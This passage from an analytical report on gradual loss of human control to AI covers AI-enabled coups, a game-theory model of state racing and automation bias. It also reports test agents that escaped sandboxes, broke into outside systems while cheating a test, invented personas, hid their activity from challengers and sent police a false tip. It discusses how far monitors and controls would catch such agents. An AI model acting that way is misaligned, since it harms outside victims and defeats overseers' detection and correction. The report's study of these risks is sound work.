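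Workers would keep some leverage. A few of the remaining workers might be very hard to do without, as air traffic controllers are today, and a strike by datacenter technicians could halt much of the economy. But they might use this power only for themselves, and their leverage would give the government a reason to automate their jobs next.

People would also still have the vote, which can be powerful without economic leverage. Retired people can't strike, yet politicians work hard to please them because so many of them vote. So the fall to a tenth would not make elections meaningless. The fall would matter most if a government considered ignoring an election or a court, because a general strike would no longer do much to stop it.

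### The curse and the coup

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that replace workers with AI to face incentives like those of oil states, with far more at stake. These incentives could harm people without anyone intending it, since a finance minister with money for either a university or a datacenter might choose the one that will bring in more revenue.

Drago and Laine want more democratic institutions, but doubt that these would last on their own, because the curse could take hold while people were still building them. So they also want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful and that no central authority controls. For example, a nurse with an AI assistant running on her own computer might be able to treat many more patients. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it works only while a nurse with an AI does better than the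 AI alone.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, considers how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project could deliberately use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. According to its summary, a leader could replace the soldiers and civil servants he relies on with AI systems loyal only to him, as Aschenbrenner feared. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into AI that other people trusted, or a few officials could keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

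Today, a president who lost an election and refused to leave would need thousands of election officials, police officers and soldiers to go along with him. If AI systems ran the police and the army and obeyed only him, a dozen people might be enough. Someone would have to plan such a coup, and an auditor might discover the plan in time. Nobody planned what happened at the water ministry, so an auditor would have found only a series of sensible purchases. The minister also ended up with less power, unlike the plotters of a successful coup.

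Gradually replacing officials with AI can make a coup easier even if nobody intends it, because each official who retires without a human successor is one fewer person who might refuse an illegal order. It is less clear how much protection such people provide. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscript armies did not make coups against democracies less likely. Argentina had conscription during the coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973. Conscripts did refuse to join a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle of France, but Ingesson and colleagues consider this an exception. Officers' attitudes probably matter more, and AI could replace officers too.

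A coup could also end with nobody in control of the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check.

### Could a government withdraw the safeguards?

To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best AI with several groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would do little about the water ministry's problem. Even against a coup, they protect people only if the government can't easily scrap them.

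A government could quickly rewrite its own principles. Audits are harder to stop if a court or the legislature appoints the auditors, but a government could classify a project and shut the auditors out on grounds of national security. Having several suppliers offers more protection. A president who wanted drones that would fire on a crowd would have to win over or seize each company that refused to supply them, which would take time and involve people who might reveal the plan. Aschenbrenner's Project would weaken this protection from the start, because it would bring the core researchers together in one secure facility.

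An AI that refused illegal orders would be the nearest substitute for a soldier with a conscience. But it would also be disobeying its government, which a defense ministry might regard as a loss of control. It would refuse only until somebody retrained it, so citizens would need a say in who could do that.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to give each citizen a key to part of the country's computing power has an advantage over these safeguards, because citizens could enforce it themselves. Suppose the keys cover 40% of the country's computing power and half the holders withhold theirs in protest. If the chips can't run without the keys, a fifth of the country's computing power stops at once. This would hurt a government that used those chips to collect taxes and run its offices.

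The government could get around the protest in several ways. It could build new datacenters whose chips needed no keys, and the old chips would be out of date within a few years. It could also buy keys from people who needed money. A cautious government would have kept the army's chips out of the scheme from the start for security reasons, so the protest would not affect the drones.

The state could also demand the keys. In 1933 President Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand over most of their gold for $20.67 an ounce, and early the next year the government raised the price to $35. This happened in a democracy, during a banking crisis. A race to superintelligence would give officials at least as good an excuse, since they could say the country needed every chip for its defense.

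Cash payments would be even easier to cut. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised bigger dividends.

The keys would therefore let people resist for perhaps a year or two, while the government built replacement datacenters. A law could extend that time by requiring keys in every new datacenter, including the army's, with inspectors who did not answer to the president. But a government that ignored the courts could ignore that law too. The keys ultimately depend on officials and soldiers refusing to help take them away, which is one more reason to keep some people in those jobs.

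### Conquest would be quicker

Supporters of the security strategies can reply that conquest by a rival would end citizens' influence much sooner than automation at home would. Norway's history supports them. The country has had oil wealth for about half a century without obvious harm to its democracy, but the German invasion of 1940 ended democratic government there in two months. Norwegians recovered it only because Germany lost the war. If a rival used superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly, there might be no outside power left to liberate the countries it conquered.

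This reply is strong, and the oil evidence supports it. If established democracies usually withstand government revenue that doesn't come from their citizens, Americans may have more to fear from a hostile state with superintelligence than from their own government. Citizens who lose influence slowly also have some time to notice and correct the loss. A voter could sensibly accept a more powerful and secretive defense ministry for ten years to avoid permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship.

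The strength of the reply depends on how likely conquest is. Mazarr doubts that any country could suddenly gain a monopoly. If he is right, citizens could give up a great deal of influence to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. The reply also doesn't address what happens after victory. The winning government would still have its AI, and Katzke and Futerman warned that whoever ran the project could have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens.

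A country can prepare for conquest and still keep some safeguards. Buying military AI from several suppliers, or letting judges inspect the AI's instructions, would probably slow the country down very little. Keeping enough human officials and soldiers to refuse an illegal order, or letting citizens withhold part of the country's computing power, would hold it back more, so a government that feared losing the race would be most tempted to drop those two safeguards.

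## Does competition between states protect human control or erode it?

Competition between states has sometimes given ordinary people more influence, as when governments at war extended the vote to the men they were drafting. AI could reverse this effect by letting governments win wars with drones and software instead of conscripts.

The security strategies recommend adopting AI faster to avoid falling under a rival's power. Kulveit and colleagues think the pressure to keep up is a main reason people would lose influence. The two sides largely agree about how governments will behave when they fear falling behind, but they disagree about whether keeping up with rivals also keeps a country's people in control.

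### A race with two speeds

A simple calculation shows how two sensible governments could leave each other worse off. Suppose two states are racing to build superintelligence, and each can develop it carefully or hastily. Careful development carries a 2% chance of losing control of the AI, and hasty development carries a 20% chance. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, but a hasty state beats a careful one 90% of the time. Each state assigns a value of 100 to finishing first and keeping control, and 0 to its rival doing so. If the state that finishes first loses control, both get minus 100.

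Suppose each state scores a controlled win as 100, a rival's controlled win as 0, and a loss of control by either state as minus 100. If both are careful, each has a 49% chance of a controlled win and there is a 2% chance that the winner loses control, so each state's expected score is 47. If one state hurries while the other stays careful, its chance of a controlled win rises to 72%. The chance that either state loses control also rises, to 18.2%, but the hurrying state's expected score still increases to 53.8, while the careful state's falls to minus 8.4. The careful state therefore does better by hurrying too. When both hurry, each has an expected score of 20, and the chance of losing control is 20% instead of 2%.

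The result changes if leaders think losing control is three times as bad:

| What a state does | Its result if the rival is careful | Its result if the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with loss of control at −100 | 47 | −8.4 |
| Hasty, with loss of control at −100 | 53.8 | 20 |
| Careful, with loss of control at −300 | 43 | −44.8 |
| Hasty, with loss of control at −300 | 17.4 | −20 |

If losing control is valued at minus 300, a state with a careful rival does better by being careful too, so mutual care is stable. Mutual haste is also stable, because a state that slows down alone sees its payoff drop from minus 20 to minus 44.8. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. With these numbers, a state should be careful if it sees roughly an even chance that its rival will be. Mutual care becomes stable at about minus 142, so restraint is possible without leaders becoming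 vastly more afraid of losing control.

Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. If each state values a win by a rival that keeps control of its AI at minus 100 instead of 0, rushing is again the better choice against a careful rival, even when loss of control is valued at minus 300. Officials who describe a rival's victory as the end of their country therefore make a race harder to avoid, however much they also fear the AI.

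The calculation supports the usual reply to calls for restraint, that a country that slows down alone may hand power to a less careful rival. Against a hasty rival, care reduces the chance that somebody loses control only from 20% to 18.2%, because the rival will probably finish first anyway. It also reduces the careful state's own chance of finishing first from 50% to 10%. If a rival's win is again valued at 0, slowing down alone makes sense only if the state considers loss of control about 17 times as bad as a controlled win is good. This argument is strong, but both states can make it about each other, and if both believe it, they will race even though neither wanted to.

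The incentive to rush also depends on how much rushing improves a state's chance of finishing first. If loss of control is valued at minus 100, rushing against a careful rival is worthwhile only if the hasty state would finish first at least 79% of the time. Anything that speeds up careful development, such as sharing safety research with the rival, makes restraint easier to sustain.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a fuller model, in which several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed. Enmity between the teams increased the danger, as it does here. More surprisingly, so did knowing about the other teams' progress, partly because a team that knows it is behind has reason to take more risks. This complicates plans that rely on inspections, although the teams in the model could not make agreements or punish anyone for breaking them.

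### What the race leaves out

The percentages in the two-state race example are invented, and no government will know its actual percentages. The example also leaves out that states can watch each other and respond during the race, or attack before it ends. Its most important omission is that humans could lose control gradually, without any single step causing the loss.

Suppose an army automates fifty tasks over twenty years, starting with ordering spare parts and ending with choosing targets. Each step saves time and reduces the army's remaining ability to manage without AI by 4%. Nobody would call any single step a loss of control, but by the end the army has 13% of that ability left. If its country then builds superintelligence first, and the system is obedient, the country's score in the calculation is still the full 100.

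The army faces a small version of the same race at each of the fifty steps. The advantage over the rival is visible within months, while the loss of skill is slight and comes much later, so haste nearly always looks better. The calculation also assigns its 100 to "the state" and leaves out whether citizens still have a say in what the state does with its victory.

### Could forecasts and loyal agents offset the pressure?

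Hendrycks and colleagues list erosion of control under competitiveness in their table of threats, and they propose to counter it with AI forecasts and fiduciary duties for AI agents. A forecast helps when a leader has misjudged the danger. But in the race where loss of control is scored at minus 100, both governments hurry even though they already know the odds.

A forecast that persuaded both states to count losing control as minus 300 would allow both to be careful. If it persuaded only one, nothing would change, because the other would still hurry and the persuaded state would do best to hurry too. A published forecast that both states trust is therefore much more useful than an excellent one that an intelligence agency keeps secret.

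Forecasts are less likely to prevent a gradual loss of human control. A general might believe a forecast that automating supply planning will leave no officer able to plan a convoy in ten years, and still automate it because a rival's convoys already move faster.

Giving AI agents fiduciary duties to their users wouldn't make states compete less fiercely, just as having loyal lawyers on both sides doesn't make a lawsuit less adversarial. A general's AI would explain the risk and ask for consent, and the general would give it. Asking also takes time, so an army whose agents asked less often would have an advantage.

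Within one country, the law can remove the advantage a company gains by letting AI agents act unchecked. The United States, for example, generally limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before a long rest. Because the limit applies to every company, a careful one doesn't lose customers to a rival with exhausted drivers. A similar rule for AI agents could protect a freight company whose managers want to keep checking the agents' decisions. No authority can impose such a rule on two rival armies, so their governments would have to agree to a treaty. Such rules should therefore offset competition between companies much better than competition between states.

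### How people treat advice from AI

Governments often promise that a person will make the final decision. How much this protects human control depends on whether the person still exercises judgment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, can weaken that judgment.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among people who knew the most.

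This suggests that adopting AI quickly is risky, because if an army gives it to everyone at once, many of its people will for some time know only a little about it. More knowledge seems to help, which is mildly encouraging. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no commander waiting and no lives at stake, so the bias could be larger or smaller in a real headquarters.

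Familiarity with AI may not be enough to protect human control, either. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people spending less and less time checking a chatbot's answers, and relying on them even when they knew the answers were wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". It also describes a Princeton paper that found chatbots' habit of agreeing with users gave people false confidence. Competition makes this worse, because an analyst who checks everything produces fewer reports than a colleague who doesn't.

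### Simulated nuclear crises

If leaders take advice from AI in a crisis, it matters what AI tends to recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling more than 300 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent saw the action but did not learn from the game that it was unintended.

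The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when each side found the other credible. Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. These results cast doubt on any plan that relies on clear threats to keep a crisis calm, at least if models like these are advising the leaders.

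Deadlines changed the models' behavior. Against other models, Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to one-third with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from zero to three-quarters. GPT-5.2 seemed passive without a deadline, but was willing to launch strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat under one. A defense ministry that tested such a model in unhurried exercises could get very different advice from it in an emergency.

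The game may have encouraged conflict, because every match ended with a winner and one of the two states had a leader inclined to take risks. No people played the same game, so Payne cannot show that people would have been calmer. He does cite an earlier experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. That experiment used older models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since replaced the ones in Payne's games. In both experiments the models made the decisions, whereas a president would hear from human advisers as well as AI.

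### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report written partly with a chatbot. The episode became widely known on September 18 through CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ten days later in The Intercept, Biddle complained that people worried about rogue AI were ignoring a real danger (*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The other accounts draw on CNN's report, so they do not confirm it independently.

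The fullest of these accounts is Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

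The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to CNN's report, as quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026), two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the mission. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst found the error, but the other accounts say officials did.

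CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and neither the US nor the Chinese government had commented officially by September 21.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of the anonymous sources, and an earlier case gives some reason for caution about it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces tracked it for weeks, until a search in Saudi Arabia found none. AI played no part in that intelligence error, and the two governments quarreled but did not fight. However, they had weeks to arrange the search, while in 2026 aircraft were reportedly flying before anyone had examined how the report came to be written.

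Humans barely kept control in this episode. An analyst chose the tool, officers planned the mission and officials stopped it, and no AI escaped or disobeyed. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the official format made a chatbot's mistake look like finished intelligence.

Competition helps explain why the analyst had such a tool. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary, officials argue that AI speeds up battlefield decisions and that the United States must not be behind if it has to fight China. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every classification level. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", while officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. The policy was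 meant to prepare for conflict with China, but it may have helped bring one closer. The evidence does not show that a slower rollout would have prevented the mistake.

*Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the government to give its inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter cites public reports that an AI targeting system used outdated geographic data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The strike hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people rather than the AI. Both accounts may be right, since people are responsible for keeping a system's data current and checking its recommendations.

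Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led much of the Pentagon's early work on AI, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Human expertise had therefore declined through neglect before the military began using AI to fill the gap. Competition with China did not start the decline, but it makes using AI more tempting than spending years training new specialists.

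### American and Chinese rules on the use of force

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and a race between states would create many such cases.

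This is the department's own policy, so a later secretary can change it without asking Congress. In early 2026 Platformer pointed out, in writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, that no federal statute addressed autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted explicit guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted companies to allow every lawful use, which permits a great deal when few laws apply.

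The U.S. military used Claude in the attack on Iran even though the government had announced a ban on Anthropic's technology, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI tools searched intelligence for possible targets and flagged them to commanders. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI in classified systems. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed virtually nothing about the terms. Voters cannot easily judge how much human control the military keeps if they don't know what it has bought.

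At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them very narrowly. Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, which few commanders would want. In a 2022 paper, China treated weapons as acceptable if people could suspend them at any time. Its military has also written for years about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up decisions. The Communist Party has its own reason to keep weapons controllable, because it wants the armed forces to answer to the party, but this gives Chinese citizens no control over them.

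In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a good sign that rivals can rule out some uses of AI, though neither country had to give up much. But it does not cover the analysis a leader receives before deciding. In the case of the Chinese ship, too, a person would have ordered the boarding, based on a false report.

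If American troops had boarded the ship by mistake, the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September might have helped Washington explain what had happened, but Beijing would still have had to believe the explanation.

### When armed forces accept delay

Armed forces have sometimes kept people in control even though doing so slowed their operations. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, so that nobody could use the weapons without a code from higher up. A delayed code could have left them useless in a war, but he thought unauthorized use was the greater danger. The Navy, which worried about losing contact with its submarines, kept such locks off submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

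During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American plane, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Operators take longer than computers to decide whether an approaching object is a missile, so the board was accepting some added risk from real missiles.

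These cases suggest that competition does not always drive people out of decisions, and that human control lasts longest where a force can safely wait. A president with missiles hidden on submarines has time to doubt a warning. Warships, by contrast, carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. This supports Mazarr's case for resilience, since a country that can absorb a first blow has less need to let machines decide quickly. Many military decisions also leave time for a human check. A cargo ship is slow, so the Americans could probably have spent an hour asking Hawaii about the original manifest without harm.

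Armed forces also have a strong reason to control their own weapons. An air-defense battery that shoots down friendly planes kills their own people, and a bomb that goes off without orders could start a war they didn't choose. Competition can therefore protect commanders' control over machines, because unreliable weapons make it harder to win. But it gives commanders no similar reason to protect the public's control over them, and they may not mind if machines replace soldiers who can refuse orders.

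## Would loss of control arrive as an event that can be detected?

The security strategies need losses of control to be nearly as easy to notice as an air-defense battery shooting down a friendly plane, which its commander finds out about within minutes. A state can deter only a project it can see, inspectors can enforce only a threshold they can check, and an emergency team needs a breach to respond to. Gradual disempowerment may never involve such a project, threshold or breach, because people could lose their influence through many lawful steps that each improve a service.

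In the summer and autumn of 2026, two AI companies and a British government laboratory disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real organizations. Their reports are the best evidence so far of how quickly people notice when an agent exceeds its limits.

### Who noticed, and when

The most serious case began inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first sign to May 12, when an agent in training that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents. By the end of May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this, but the people who led the response to a security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant it was. They fixed the problems they had found and restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet by July 8, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

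The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and passwords. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, caught the intrusion within days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, the day agents gained full control of one of its own research clusters. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. The agents did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

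The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic could contact only two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case that the first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

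The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was much quicker. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic from a cybersecurity exercise on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, covers 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm and stressed that no agent had escaped, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

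Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, some of them on the websites of federal, state and local agencies. Claude models worked around restrictions on data, ran commands on an outside server and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. In one case, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

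| Case | When it began | When the operator understood | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | May 12, with the break-in on July 11 | July 20 | An OpenAI team saw part of it in May, and Hugging Face detected the break-in |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | July 24 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for outside reviewers |
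| AISI's exercise | July 25 | July 28 | AISI's general security monitoring |
| False police tip | July 18 | About two months later | Anthropic (the police had filed it as spam) |

### What the cases show about escape

These cases support treating loss of control as a security incident. Each one had records, dates and identifiable victims, and the operators could stop the activity quickly once they understood it. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began.

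However, people at OpenAI had seen important evidence about seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. Better alarms would help, but somebody also has to tell the right colleagues what an alarm means. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity after any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false.

Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but could not tell whether anyone had ordered the attack, which is the position Danzig had feared governments would face. OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If the target had been a defense ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might have spent those five days planning a response against China.

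Detection also relied heavily on AI. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. OpenAI's current monitors read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The company says they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had run them on these tests.

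Such monitoring works as long as agents write down what they are doing. OpenAI's agents were very open about it, but the agent in the British exercise was less open and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged its code in public.

None of the reports describes an agent trying to get free for its own sake. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a very hard test, and many kept attacking Hugging Face after they already had the answer. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal and mainly blamed a setup error, since the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. None of the reports describes a model copying its own weights to outside computers, either, so the operators could end the activity by shutting down their own machines. That would not work against the self-sovereign agents that Ball expects.

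The cases provide little evidence of how soon anyone would notice an agent that wanted to hide and had somewhere to go. The public also knows only about the cases that somebody found. On the other hand, the testers had switched off many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

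### How fast AI is taking over AI research

A ten-week delay is more dangerous if AI improves a lot in that time. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish such figures, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how each laboratory divides its computing power.

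IT Home's *Claude Already Leads 26% of Anthropic's Internal AI R&D* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of this work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of the work AI did. "Led" roughly means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, but AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

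Claude graded its own contribution, which is a reason for caution. The cutoff for "led" may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. Suppose Claude did 60% of a typical task in February and 75% in August, and a task counts as "led" at 70%. The index would jump even though the work had changed only moderately. The figure also doesn't show whether the quarter of the work that Claude leads is the most important quarter.

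METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. If that is right, progress that used to take a year now takes six months, and would take ten without AI's help. That speedup is large but far below the tenfold acceleration that Aschenbrenner imagined. METR also found that AI was helping researchers but could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

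OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Both have products to sell, but they also see unreleased models before almost anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that designs its own successor is neither imminent nor inevitable, but warns that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". METR's findings are consistent with these forecasts but do not confirm them, because an AI that can help with research may not be able to run it.

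### Why speed makes both kinds of loss more likely

Fast automation shortens the time people have to notice a mistake. If AI research ran at ten times today's speed, the ten weeks OpenAI took to understand the incident after the first note would contain almost two years of progress at the present pace, and the seven months before Anthropic found its earliest case would contain almost six. An agent that people could easily have contained when it first misbehaved might have far more capable successors by the time anybody read the logs. Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to fear this kind of accident, even though none has happened.

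The same speed would also hasten a gradual loss of control, because courts, unions and legislatures do not speed up along with AI research. The water ministry took seven years to go from better forecasts to hourly decisions that nobody could check. If a much better system had arrived every six months, the ministry might have made that change in two years, and the analysts who remembered the old methods would have had less time to object. If a legislature needed three years to pass a law on AI in government, agencies would already have replaced the systems the law was written for.

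AI laboratories may experience both kinds of loss together. IT Home reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and that people review about 50 of the most urgent. A separate system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000. This arrangement is sensible because nobody could read 100,000 transcripts a week, and people still choose the rules. But AI now does nearly all the monitoring, and the people who review 50 transcripts have to trust the system that selected those transcripts.

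Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams, so that the evaluators can report incidents and check the figures. That would make a gradual approach to an intelligence recursion easier to detect, at least at one company, but governments would still have to agree on which figure was too high.

### Signs of gradual loss in everyday use

Researchers have begun to look for gradual loss of control in ordinary conversations. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues published the largest such study, *Who's in Charge?*, in January 2026. Two of the colleagues, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI to grade them to avoid reading private messages themselves.

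The study looked for three ways a conversation could weaken someone's judgment. Claude might confirm a false belief, such as a user's theory that the neighbors are spying on him. It might make a moral judgment for him, such as declaring his girlfriend manipulative. Or it might write a breakup message that he sends word for word. The potential for severe distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments, and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms were much more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70.

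These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The study found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not establish why. Users tended to rate these conversations higher than others. Ratings were lower when users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgments or words, but not when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on customer ratings might therefore make the problem worse.

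The study measured the potential for harm and only occasionally found signs of actual harm. It also covered individuals using one company's product. Good advice can take away an institution's power to decide for itself just as bad advice can, so the study's test might have flagged none of the conversations at the water ministry.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that a drop in approvals does not necessarily mean people are giving up control. New users of Anthropic's programming agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which may be a better way to supervise.

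Measures for whole economies are less developed. Labor's share of income and its share of tax revenue are candidates, because they indicate how much companies and governments need workers. In the United States, however, labor's share of income began to fall around 2000, long before AI could have caused it. Researchers have suggested tracking how staff at AI laboratories spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to equipment instead of salaries. A government could collect the same figures for its own ministries.

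### A warning list for gradual loss

Indications and warning could work for gradual loss too, if people agreed on the signs before anyone had a reason to explain them away. But the list would have to describe institutions, whereas the seven indicators from the Institute for Security and Technology describe the behavior of AI systems. It might look like this:

| Warning sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
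|---|---|---|
| The state needs people's work less | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Company profits grew faster than wages |
| Officials stop overruling AI | Share of recommendations they change, and how long they take to decide | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| AI chooses the options | Share of the options in official papers that a person proposed | The AI's options are better |
| Nobody can do the work unaided | Results of a yearly week without the AI | The old methods were always worse |
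| AI supervises AI | Share of flagged actions that a person reviews | Most of the flags are trivial |
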